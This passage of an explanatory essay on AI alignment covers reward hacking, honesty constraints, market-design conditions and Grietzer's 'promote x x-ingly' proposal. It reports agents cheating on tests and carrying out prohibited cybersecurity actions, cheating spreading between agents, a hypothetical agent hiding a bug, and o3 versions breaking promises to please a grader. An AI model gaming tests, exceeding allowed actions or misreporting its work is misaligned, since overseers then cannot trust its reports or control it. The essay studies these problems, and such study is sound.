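Other tests have found cheating among all the leading models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside a test's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Its figures are lower bounds, because the AI monitor that reads the agents' records may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in cybersecurity tests, then carried them out anyway. AISI also warns that the harm could grow even if the cheating rate stays the same, because more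 capable models may find more damaging methods that are harder to detect.

Compliance may also depend on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and fell to 34 per cent when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

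The habit also carried over to new problems. With no teammates' work to look at, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. A developer who tests agents one at a time may therefore underestimate how often they will cheat in a team. Vaid's results suggest both marking cheats as rejected and hiding them from other agents.

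### Honesty as a constraint or as one aim among several

A developer who wants an honest model can forbid dishonesty or subtract a penalty for it from the training objective. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* for forbidding it. They would train AI systems for competence, meaning success at solving the user's actual problem, with accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints. Their honesty constraint says that a model should not seek approval by making statements that are false or misleading according to its own probabilities, by strategically omitting information, or by expressing more or less confidence than it has.

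Kazeev and Phan's main argument is that deception sometimes leads to better outcomes. Patients may be more likely to complete a treatment if a doctor exaggerates how well it works. A model trained only on patients' health would learn to exaggerate too, because it would be rewarded for good results whether they came from an honest answer or a lie. Kazeev and Phan compare this with flattery, which is deception that wins approval instead of better outcomes.

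A penalty for lying may not be enough to keep a model honest. Suppose 70 patients in 100 complete a treatment after an honest description and 80 after an exaggerated one, and each completed treatment is worth 1. If the penalty for exaggerating to the whole group is 5, exaggerating still scores 5 higher than honesty. A penalty of 15 makes honesty better, but if exaggeration gets 20 more patients to complete some other treatment, the model will lie about that one. To be sure that one penalty is large enough for every treatment, the developer must know the largest gain that lying could bring, whereas a constraint against lying works without this knowledge.

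The strongest objection to a hard constraint against lying is that it forbids a lie that would save a thousand lives as firmly as one that would save a minute, so there is no limit to the harm it can leave unprevented. Someone who cares enough about patients' health to train a model to improve it needs a reason to ignore health completely whenever a lie is involved.

Kazeev and Phan answer that a model, like an honest doctor, can still choose what to emphasise and when to say it. It can also decline to answer, so it nearly always has a permitted response. This reduces the loss from the constraint in many cases, but it doesn't help when only a lie would work.

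Models can misjudge when a lie would help, so a ban on lying can improve outcomes. Suppose a model expects a lie to gain 5 in each of 100 conversations. It is right in 10, but in the other 90 the lie loses 2. Lying then gains 50 and loses 180, so a ban improves the result by 130. A constraint never raises the best attainable value, but it can raise the value that a fallible agent achieves. The argument is weaker for a model that judges lies reliably, and it doesn't show that a ban is best in every case.

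Kazeev and Phan also concede that their standard is not absolute in practice. People would replace an assistant that lectured them whenever they asked for a sales pitch, so the model may write a persuasive pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It may also omit information when the law requires it, as under the European "right to be forgotten", and should disclose the omission where it can. It may not assert anything it represents as false.

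Developers weigh honesty against usefulness when they decide where persuasion ends and deception begins, but the model doesn't repeat that weighing in each conversation, where a user's approval or a good result could influence the decision. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the standard with the reasons for it, so that researchers, regulators and affected communities can challenge the developers' choice of boundary.

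## Does agreement survive approximate conditions and stronger optimisation?

Estimated values rarely satisfy an exact condition. For example, if the three totals in the triple condition for gross substitutes are all 11, raising one pair's value from 6 to 6.01 breaks the required tie for the highest total. Lehmann (2020) notes in *Quality of local equilibria in discrete exchange economies* that every gross substitutes valuation has valuations arbitrarily close to it that violate the condition.

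The violation hardly matters in this small case, where a greedy agent limited to two items loses at most 0.01. With many items, small errors can cause much larger losses.

### Small errors in value

Roughgarden and colleagues call a valuation w *ε-close* to gross substitutes if some gross substitutes valuation v satisfies

v(S) ≤ w(S) ≤ (1 + ε)v(S)

for every set S. They show that welfare guarantees can collapse under this definition, even when v is just a fixed amount plus a separate value for each item.

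Their proof relies on hiding the bidders' preferences from the auctioneer. Suppose there are ten bidders and a million items, secretly divided at random into ten equal sets, one per bidder. Each bidder values a bundle at 0.1 plus the fraction of their own set that it contains. If everybody gets their own set, welfare is 11. The proof then changes the values by at most 20 per cent, so that a bundle with close to a tenth of its items from the bidder's own set is valued only by its size. Almost every bundle the auctioneer might ask about is like this, so the auctioneer cannot learn from the answers who wants what. An allocation made of such bundles is worth only about 2.1.

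By a standard probability bound, the chance that a question reveals anything is below one in 200 million. With ten million items, it is below one in 10⁸⁰. The collapse depends on the problem being very large. With only 100,000 items, roughly one in 30 questions about a random half of the items would reveal something.

The result also depends on the fixed 0.1. If receiving nothing were worth exactly 0, the auctioneer could ask each bidder about each item separately and give it to the highest bidder. Every answer would be accurate to within a factor of 1 + ε, and so would the resulting welfare. With the fixed 0.1, a single item adds 0.00001 to a value of 0.1, while the permitted error is 0.02, 2,000 times as much. Greedy choice depends on what each item adds, which a small percentage error in the total can hide.

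Guarantees weaken more slowly if there is also a limit on how much an item's marginal value can rise as the set grows. Suppose an item never adds more than α times as much to a larger set as to a smaller one inside it, so that α = 1 is submodularity. If the valuation is also ε-close to a fixed amount plus a separate value for each item, greedy choice under a matroid constraint achieves at least (1 − 3ε)/α of the best value, and the Kelso–Crawford auction achieves at least 1/(α + 2ε) of the best welfare. With ε = 0.05 and α = 1.1, the guarantees are about 77 per cent for greedy choice and 83 per cent for the auction.

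The auction is less robust when bidders want approximately one item each and value the items differently. Its loss may then stay above zero even as the errors shrink to zero, but it still achieves at least half of the best possible welfare if the valuations are submodular.

The auctioneer can also ask bidders what they would buy at given prices. Under exact gross substitutes, the answers add no information, because the auctioneer can calculate them greedily from bidders' values. When the condition holds only approximately, the answers are much more informative than values alone, and are enough to estimate the best possible welfare to within a factor of 1 + ε. The proof uses a linear programme in which bidders may receive fractions of bundles. Allowing fractions doesn't raise the best welfare under gross substitutes, so it can increase that welfare by at most a factor of 1 + ε when values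 are ε-close. The method doesn't produce an allocation that achieves the best welfare, and Roughgarden and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm can always find a nearly optimal one.

### The distance between submodular and gross substitutes values

No fixed margin of error is enough to let a designer replace every submodular valuation with one that satisfies gross substitutes. Dobzinski, Feige and colleagues (2022) prove in *Are Gross Substitutes a Substitute for Submodular Valuations?* that, with m items, the worst-case ratio between the two valuations grows at least in proportion to log m / log log m, which increases very slowly but without limit.

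The proof uses valuations in which item values add up until they reach a cap. Suppose a and b are worth 1 each, c is worth 2, and the cap is 2. Each triple total adds the value of one item alone to the value of the other two together. The total is 3 when a or b is the single item and 4 when c is, so the highest total occurs only once. Gross substitutes requires two interchangeable items to replace each other at least as well as a third item replaces either of them. This example violates that requirement, because b adds 1 for somebody who has a but nothing for somebody who has c.

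In this valuation, the highest total exceeds the next by a third, which is the largest proportion by which any submodular valuation can fail a three-item test. Every submodular valuation therefore comes fairly close to passing each test, yet some are far from every gross substitutes valuation. A designer cannot infer from small failures on groups of three that the whole valuation is nearly gross substitutes.

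The 63 per cent guarantee for greedy choice does not depend on gross substitutes, so being far from that condition does not affect it. The result only rules out deriving a similar guarantee by first finding a nearby gross substitutes valuation.

### Bounded complementarity

When α is above 1, items can be complements, but only to a limited extent. Lehmann shows that some welfare guarantees decline gradually as α rises. If an auctioneer gives out items one at a time, each to the bidder for whom it adds the most value at that point, the final welfare, W, is at least 1/(1 + α) of the best possible.

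To see why, let each item's gain be the value it added when the auctioneer gave it out. These gains sum to W. Suppose all bidders keep what they have and also receive their bundles from the best allocation. Each extra item adds at most α times what it would have added to that bidder when the auctioneer gave it out, which was at most the item's gain. The extra items therefore add at most αW in total, so the best allocation is worth at most W + αW.

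For example, Ann values a printer and a cartridge at 2 each and 8 together. The second item adds three times as much as it would alone, so α is 3. Ben values the printer at 2.1 and has no use for the cartridge. The auctioneer gives the printer to Ben and the cartridge to Ann, for a welfare of 4.1. Giving both to Ann would yield 8, so the auctioneer achieves about half of the best possible welfare, more than the guaranteed quarter.

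If Ben could then sell the printer to Ann, for whom it would now add 6, they would reach the best allocation. But trading single items until no further trade helps is guaranteed to reach only 1/(1 + α²) of the best welfare, or a tenth when α is 3. If the printer and cartridge are worthless apart, no finite α describes the valuation, so there is no guarantee.

Equilibrium prices are less robust than welfare guarantees when the conditions hold only approximately. Lehmann measured how close an allocation and its prices come to a Walrasian equilibrium, and found simple economies in which the highest achievable score is zero. So when complementarity is limited, a designer can still guarantee a fraction of the maximum welfare, but cannot guarantee prices at which everyone gets nearly their favourite bundle.

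### The cost of checking

Checking every case of the triple condition is impractical for large valuations. The auction with hidden preferences suggests that no test based on values alone can be both fast and reliable, although this is an inference from Roughgarden and colleagues' proof, not a theorem they state.

If the bidders' values really depended only on the size of a bundle, with each item adding the same amount, they would satisfy gross substitutes. The valuations with hidden preferences cannot all satisfy it, because if they did, the auctioneer could find the best allocation with a manageable number of questions. To distinguish these two cases reliably, a test would have to find one of the rare revealing bundles, and the number of questions this takes grows exponentially with the number of items.

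Spot checks can show that a valuation violates the condition, but a designer needs to know how a large valuation was built to be confident that it satisfies the condition.

### Choosing the best of n answers

Agreement can also fail because the optimiser gets stronger while the objectives stay the same. A simple case is *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, and a larger n optimises it more strongly.

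Let u be an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, so that a random answer is equally likely to have any rank. Suppose the true reward at rank u is u − u⁹. It rises to about 0.68 at a rank of 0.76, then falls to 0 at the top, where answers score well by exploiting flaws in the reward model. If we choose the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, the average of uᵏ is n/(n + k), so the average true reward is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 9).

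| Answers sampled | Average proxy rank | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem about such curves in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It applies to methods, including best-of-n, that shift probability steadily towards higher proxy scores as their strength increases. With these methods, the average true reward only rises, only falls, rises and then falls (as here), or falls and then rises.

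The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. One counterexample is a true reward of 13u − 23u² + 12u³ at rank u. Its average is 1.83 for one answer, 1.97 for two and 1.88 for nine, and then rises towards 2, so the curve turns twice. The proof applies a result about averaging a fixed function to a function that changes with n, the number of answers.

For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the true reward itself turns at most once as the proxy rank rises. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves the case in which it rises and then falls. One more answer changes the average true reward by

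the sum over all ranks u of (slope of the true reward at u) × uⁿ(1 − u).

The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n answers all rank below u and the next one ranks above it. Ranks below the peak contribute gains, because the true reward is still rising there, and ranks above the peak contribute losses. As n grows, uⁿ shrinks faster at low ranks than at high ones, so the gains shrink relative to the losses. Once the losses are larger, they stay larger, so adding another answer can switch from helpful to harmful only once. This is known as a *single-crossing* argument.

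A developer who knows that the condition holds can stop optimising when true reward first declines. But the condition may hold for each question and still fail for the average across questions. If true reward peaks early on easy questions and late on hard ones, the average can rise and fall several times.

In one of Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, the proxy misjudged only the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers. A rule that sometimes picked a lower-scoring answer achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. To tune the rule, developers need true rewards for a sample of answers, perhaps from a more expensive evaluator.

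### Correlated proxies

A natural way to check a proxy is to measure its correlation with the true reward in ordinary use. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing the optimised policy with a reference policy. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is a positive number r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits.

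Optimising a proxy can produce a policy that does worse than the reference policy, even when the proxy and the true reward are highly correlated under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally often between two actions, with rewards of 0 and 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. A third action, which the reference policy never takes, has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −100. The correlation is 1, because it depends only on the actions the reference policy takes, but an agent that maximises the proxy always takes the third action.

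Including the third action in the data may not help much. If the reference policy takes it once in a million steps, the correlation falls only to 0.98.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive what a correlation does guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let g be the new policy's average proxy reward. Its true reward then exceeds the reference policy's by at least

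rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Here χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically and very large if the new policy often does what the reference policy rarely does. The bound does not apply if the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does.

Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1.25, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. If χ² is 5, the bound is −0.4, so the same proxy gain could come with a loss of true reward. For the agent that always takes the one-in-a-million action, χ² is about a million and the bound is about −197, which almost exactly matches the actual change in true reward.

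Liu and colleagues train policies to maximise this lower bound, which amounts to preparing for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They compared their method with the one from *Correlated Proxies*, which also penalises departures from the reference policy. The tests covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a small gardening task and RLHF. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy rewarded speed while the true reward counted commuting time. The new method did better in the worst case and remained competitive on the true reward.

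A method that optimises for the worst case would be expected to get better worst-case results. Some of the benefit came from more accurate estimates of departures from the reference policy, since the older method improved when it used the same estimates. The researchers excluded runs that went outside the reference policy's experience from the worst-case scores, and separately reported how often such behaviour occurred. The scores therefore don't cover the behaviour for which correlation provides no information.

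The method also needs a value for r, which developers cannot measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and chose the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. If the actual correlation is lower than the assumed r, the true reward can fall below the bound.

### More capable agents and larger policy sets

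Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example in which a model can produce five answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Proxy score | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| True reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The proxy and the true reward rank the three most common answers in the same order. A tester who reads 20 random answers has a 44 per cent chance of seeing no others. The average true reward is 0.31 for a single answer and 0.68 for the best of eight. It then falls to 0.29 for the best of 100 and 0.10 for the best of 1,000, because the optimiser almost always selects the rare answer that the proxy overrates most.

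This suggests that a condition a developer has verified on a small set of policies may fail for a more capable agent, which can carry out more policies. None of these works proves this for real AI systems. Single-peakedness, gross substitutes and the absence of reversals all carry over from a set to its subsets, but may not carry over to a larger set. If a coding agent's three tools are gross substitutes, any two of them are as well, but adding a fourth tool that works only in combination with one of the others breaks the condition. Skalse and colleagues' theorems likewise imply that two reward functions may be unhackable on a finite set of policies but become hackable once the agent can make every small adjustment to a policy.

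Wahi proves that enlarging a set of policies never reduces the maximum amount by which a proxy can overstate the true reward. An agent's distance from its original behaviour is a less reliable guide to the danger, because a small change can lead straight to the proxy's errors while a large one can lead away from them. In the example, choosing the higher-scoring of just two answers would lower the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18 if the proxy instead gave its highest score, 0.90, to the common but worthless answer 1 and scored the others 0.50, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.10.

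Greater capability can also help, because the larger set of policies may contain better ones that follow the rules. The developer still has to check the condition again, which is easier if the proxy needs only a few corrections. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) repeatedly train an agent on a proxy, ask people to compare its behaviour with a reference policy's, and use the comparisons to correct the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, their method matched or outperformed the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons to reach good performance. Each round reveals flaws that the current agent has learned to exploit, but a stronger agent may find others.

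## Can an alignment target be shaped so that procedure and outcome agree?

If a problem fails a condition for agreement, the designer can sometimes change the problem. The designer can permit fewer actions or tasks, describe the same options in different terms, bundle complements so that agents deal with them as one item, or choose rules that fit what people already want. Each change can remove a conflict between procedure and outcome, but each also gives something up.

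### Fewer options or a new description

Removing options never breaks gross substitutes, single-peakedness or the absence of reversals, and it sometimes establishes them. In the earlier valuation, items a, b and c are worth 5, 4 and 4, b and c are worth 8 together, and the other pairs are worth 7. A greedy agent with two picks chose item a first and ended up with 7. If the designer removes any one item, the remaining two satisfy gross substitutes, so greedy choice is optimal for those two. But the agent gets 8 only if the designer removes item a, and still gets 7 if the designer removes b or c. If the agent has only one pick, removing item a lowers the result from 5 to 4. To decide which item to remove, the designer therefore needs some of the knowledge that greedy choice was supposed to make unnecessary.

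Restricting the tasks has a similar drawback. The new message format requires changes to two programs at once. A developer who lets a coding agent change only one program at a time avoids the problem with the format but never gets the format.

Describing the options differently can make preferences separable without removing any options. Suppose a group votes on how many words of advice and how many words of warnings a medical chatbot should give. Most people want warnings to make up a certain share of the answer, so the number of warning words they want depends on the amount of advice. Their preferences are therefore not separable, and if the group votes on each number separately, people may gain by voting dishonestly. If the group votes on the total length and the share of warnings instead, what each person wants for one may not depend on the other. Taking the median of each is then strategyproof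 if preferences on each are single-peaked. Describing a model by its impact on people had a similar advantage, because it made welfare a linear function.

But the new terms have to match how people think. Someone who wants exactly 50 words of warnings, regardless of the answer's length, has separable preferences under the old description but not under the new one. A description may also leave out something people care about, in which case any theorem applies only to what the description includes.

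### Bundling complements behind one interface

Bundling is useful when services depend on each other. Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, study markets in which AI agents buy computing services from several operators. In their example, a city's traffic agent has to send an alert before a vehicle has passed. The alert depends on camera images that must stay on the city's systems and on an AI model run by a cloud company. Neither operator will give up control of its capacity, so prices have to coordinate them.

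Each shared resource has a limited capacity and supports a block of services. The blocks are *laminar* if any two are either nested or share no services. The possible allocations then form a *polymatroid*, the counterpart of a matroid for quantities. A polymatroid caps the total for every group of services, and the caps have diminishing returns (they are submodular). If each request uses one unit, a greedy rule that admits the most valuable requests first always achieves the highest possible value.

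For example, suppose resource P can handle one request for either service 1 or service 2, and resource Q can handle one request for service 3. Each service receives one request, and these are worth 4, 5 and 4 respectively. The greedy rule admits services 2 and 3 for the best possible total, 9. Now suppose service 2 also needs resource Q. The two blocks now overlap without one containing the other, which is called a crossing. The greedy rule admits service 2 for 5 and uses up both resources, although services 1 and 3 together are worth 8.

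The caps are no longer submodular. Service 2 alone has a cap of one request, and adding service 3 leaves the cap at one. Services 1 and 2 together also have a cap of one, but adding service 3 raises it to two.

Lovén and colleagues simulated three arrangements with the same eight components and capacities: a tree with laminar blocks, the same tree with an extra link that created a crossing, and a fan in which every shared resource supported every service. The greedy rule fell short of the best possible value in 14.7 per cent of high-load rounds with the crossing, but never in the other two arrangements. The losses were small, and even the worst of 2,000 rounds reached 95.3 per cent of the best possible value. The average loss over all rounds was therefore below 1 per cent.

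The crossing also made lying profitable. VCG payments make honesty the best strategy only if the auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest reported value. When the researchers combined these payments with the greedy rule, agents facing the crossing could gain by misreporting at 13 of 20 combinations of demand and capacity, the same 13 at which the greedy rule was not optimal. Agents in the other two arrangements could never gain by misreporting.

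The proposed remedy is an *integrator*, which manages a cluster of dependent resources and sells their combined output as a single product, so buyers no longer have to assemble the complements themselves. If each task needs at most one such product and an agent's tasks do not affect one another, the agent's valuation satisfies the gross substitutes condition.

When all the resources in a cluster support the same services, the integrator can offer the capacity of the tightest resource without losing anything. When there is a crossing, it has to offer less than the cluster can deliver. In the example with three services, it might sell a total of one request, for any service. The greedy rule is then optimal for that offer, but it yields 5 when the cluster could have delivered 8. Reserving one request each for services 1 and 3 would yield 8 here, but nothing if everyone wanted service 2.

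The table shows the effect of an integrator under high load.

| Arrangement | Rounds with a greedy shortfall, without and with integrator | Units of work admitted per round, without and with integrator | Change in median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0%, 0% | 95.0, 74.6 | −16.3% |
| Tree with a crossing | 14.7%, 0% | 92.4, 74.6 | −17.0% |
| Fan | 0%, 0% | 36.8, 49.4 | +8.9% |

With the crossing, the integrator removed an average loss of less than 1 per cent but admitted 19 per cent less work. Delays fell because there was less work. The figures exclude the integrator's own processing time. The main benefit is that VCG payments make honesty the best strategy again. In the fan, where bundling loses no capacity, the integrator admitted more work, partly because its minimum price was lower.

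Rules can also create crossings. A separate cap on each service keeps the polymatroid intact, but a joint budget for services in two organisations' domains may not. When the researchers added such a budget to the tree, the greedy rule fell short in 14.4 per cent of rounds. Splitting the budget between the domains removed the shortfall but reduced the work admitted by about 10 units per round. A regulator may therefore have to choose between limiting the joint total, which is the one that matters, and setting separate limits that the market can handle exactly.

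These results come from a simulation of small, stylised networks. Lovén and colleagues also used recordings of AI agents at work. When they combined two that shared a tool, the dependencies crossed, and the greedy rule fell short in 2.6 per cent of high-load rounds. They assumed that integrators do not act strategically. The assumption matters because an interface that overstated its capacity admitted 67 tasks per round when the cluster could deliver only 50.

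The results also concern resources measured in a common unit of capacity, and moral values have no such unit. A developer could still bundle two norms that work best together, such as admitting a mistake and explaining how to fix it, and have reviewers score them as one. But someone would have to decide how much an admission without an explanation is worth, and people who see only the combined score could not check that decision.

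### Rules that fit existing wants

In school choice, respecting priorities was efficient when students and schools could keep forming mutually best pairs. A designer of AI systems can likewise try to make the permitted action the one that an agent already has reason to choose. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) compares this to a city where property rights and traffic rules make cooperation easier than conflict, so the police handle only exceptions. Chai proposes building AI systems from modules that compete for resources, designed so that aligned behaviour is each module's easiest strategy.

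Suppose a coding agent discovers a bug in work it has already submitted. If it reports the bug, it loses 2 points of credit. If it hides the bug, it runs a 20 per cent risk of a 5-point penalty, an expected loss of 1 point, so it hides the bug. If the developer restores the credit once the agent repairs the bug, and the agent loses only 0.5 points by making the repair, it does better by reporting. However, it then has less reason to avoid bugs.

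Chai concedes that no institution guarantees the best result, and aims only to make misalignment costly, detectable and correctable. Rules that fit people's existing preferences are also poor tools for changing those preferences. For example, giving priority to children who live near a school avoids many conflicts, but is of little use to a district that wants to mix children from different neighbourhoods.

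### Promoting kindness kindly

In the essay *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, Grietzer looks for values that people can promote by acting on them. The essay's formula is that an AI should "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics, and someone who cares about kindness promotes kindness kindly.

The essay draws on the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics, in which the best work belongs to a larger story and leads to more good work. Such work also tends to do well by narrower standards, such as elegant proofs, clear explanations and strong theorems. Grietzer derives a *material efficacy condition* from this, which requires a property x such that, among the actions that belong to the practice, those that best exhibit x are also roughly the best at producing more x in future. If acting x-ingly is the procedural objective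 and total future x is the outcome objective, this is an approximate guarantee, as defined earlier. It covers only mathematical actions in ordinary circumstances, so it does not rule out that bribing a government to fund mathematics would produce even more of it.

Kindness has no particular subject matter to limit the agent's options, so Grietzer uses a weaker condition. The agent must almost always have some action that is both very kind and very good at promoting kindness, even if it isn't the kindest action available. Under this condition, limiting the agent to very kind actions barely reduces how much kindness it can promote.

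The agent chooses the action with the highest sum of two terms. The first measures how kind the action is, and the second measures how kind the agent's later actions are expected to be. Both terms are capped, the second at a lower value. The agent will therefore act slightly less kindly now if this greatly increases its future kindness, but no future gain can justify a very unkind act.

A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. Let p be the kindness of an AI tutor's present action, from 0 to 10, and let F be the total kindness of its later actions. The tutor maximises

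p + 2F/(F + 100).

The second term approaches 2 as F grows but never reaches it.

| Plan | Kindness now (p) | Future kindness (F) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a pupil patiently | 10 | 100 | 11.00 |
| End the lesson slightly early to study feedback | 9.5 | 400 | 11.10 |
| Threaten schools into using the tutor | 2 | 10,000 | 3.98 |
| Win the schools' trust | 9.5 | 9,000 | 11.48 |

If the tutor cannot win the schools' trust, it ends the lesson early, giving up half a unit of kindness now to quadruple its future kindness. It refuses to threaten the schools, and so gives up 9,600 units of future kindness. If it can win their trust, it does so, and loses only 1,000 units, or 10 per cent, by refusing to threaten them. Refusing a large future gain therefore sacrifices little when a kind plan works nearly as well.

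The refusal also gives up less when the forecast is unreliable. If the threats have only a 4 per cent chance of producing 10,000 units and otherwise produce none, their expected value is 400. Refusing then gives up no expected value, even if the tutor cannot win the schools' trust. Grietzer similarly argues that the future kindness a pure maximiser would pursue is probably not the kindness people want. People know more about what it means to act kindly here and now.

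The same structure could apply to *corrigibility*, or accepting human correction. An AI that maximised its own lifetime corrigibility would have a reason to stop people from making it less corrigible, but an AI that promoted corrigibility only in corrigible ways would not resist them.

Grietzer sets four requirements for training such an agent, here applied to kindness:

- Rewarding kind actions must make the model kinder in new situations.
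- If kindness needs resources such as skills or reputation, kind actions must usually build enough of them to make up for not seeking power more generally. An actor, for example, can build a career by acting well in regional theatre, without first becoming president to attract famous directors.
- Developers must be able to keep improving both the model's kindness and every other capability they need.
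- The trained model must provide the basis for a new measure of kindness that human experts consider better, and developers must be able to repeat this process.

Some evidence suggests that training can meet the first requirement. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues devoted 5 per cent of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data to traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility. Compared with a model trained only on standard data, this model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points, and significantly worse on three. When the extra data covered only health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects on other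 models. They suspect that their data were not good enough for those models and that newer models have less room to improve.

### Does the proposal assume the harmony it needs?

The material efficacy condition almost amounts to assuming that procedure and outcome agree. The earlier restriction, that every deceptive plan has an honest alternative worth at least as much, had a similar problem.

Grietzer denies that the match between good mathematics and more good mathematics holds by definition. A value can fail the condition, as self-sacrifice might, because an agent that gives everything away has less to give next time. The condition is therefore an empirical claim, but it is harder to check than the triple condition for gross substitutes, because a designer has to predict the long-term effects of actions. The evidence comes from human practices, but a more capable AI may have unkind options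 that people never had, and agreement on a small set of actions may not hold on a larger one.

Grietzer's claim about kindness is also weaker than it first appears. The essay describes the loss as small under normal circumstances, but according to a note, this means roughly that switching to direct maximisation will not necessarily win in the long term. The loss could still be large in some cases.

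There may sometimes be no independent total to maximise. Grietzer asks whether someone who thinks Aristotle's philosophy is the greatest should fill the universe with re-enactments of ancient Greek philosophy, and calls this a bad question with only arbitrary answers. A philosopher can sensibly consider total philosophical excellence when deciding what to contribute to the subject, but it makes no sense as a way to compare whole universes. The outcome value lost by following a procedure is then undefined, as it is in pure procedural justice.

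A reader who replied to Grietzer on Substack asked why excellence for a machine should resemble human virtue. If a machine's nature is to optimise, the formula becomes "optimise optimisation optimally", which excludes nothing. The reader also objected that training human norms into a machine imposes outside standards on it, which the essay criticises in other cases. Even so, the reader regarded human virtues as the best substitute available. A developer, though, does not need kindness to be natural to machines if training can produce it reliably.

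### Ruthless competitors and extraordinary cases

Kind agents may lose to ruthless ones, and even a small disadvantage matters if it compounds. Suppose a kind group and a ruthless group start with equal resources. If the kind group's resources grow by 5 per cent a year and the ruthless group's by 6 per cent, the ruthless group will have 72 per cent of the total after a century.

Grietzer answers that ruthlessness also has drawbacks. Suppose a government sets up secret police to kill opponents of democracy, and increases their funding whenever they report finding one. The police then have a reason to keep finding opponents, and may distort the policy they were meant to serve. A ruthless AI that delegates work to subsystems runs a similar risk, whereas a kind AI can apply the same standard of kindness to every subsystem. Grietzer also cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's argument that scientists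 who care only about spreading the truth will predictably turn to methods such as fraud.

In the example, the ruthless group loses its advantage if these drawbacks reduce its growth rate by more than 1 percentage point. The secret police example shows how such drawbacks can arise, but not that they are usually large enough to remove the advantage. Courts and customers can add to them by punishing ruthless agents, so kindness may need outside rules to survive competition.

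Grietzer accepts that in extraordinary cases the best mathematics can differ from what best promotes mathematics. In one example, a billionaire promises to give $100 billion to mathematical research if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. An agent with the two bounded terms might refuse, because long division is poor mathematics and the agent gives the future gain only limited weight. The promise may be credible and the task harms nobody, so doubts about the forecast don't justify refusing.

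One solution is to treat the long division as fundraising, which Grietzer classes as a *support practice* with its own standards. But this makes it harder to say what an agent may do for the sake of mathematics. Grietzer asks whether an AI mathematician is still doing mathematics when it opens a programming tool, searches for papers, or harvests the Earth for computing power. Grietzer relies on general virtues such as kindness and honesty to set the limits, so the AI mathematician's safety depends on them.

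Like a hard constraint, the proposal also puts no limit on how much the agent can lose by refusing an unkind act.

### Learning to please the grader

A model can earn high ratings for kindness by being kind or by working out what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise.

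The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. Reward-seeking is hard to train away, because a model that predicts the grader correctly gets the same reward as a model that does what its developers intended. Making procedure and outcome agree can add to this problem. A developer who removes every case in which honesty conflicts with success also removes cases that could show whether the model is pursuing honesty or success.

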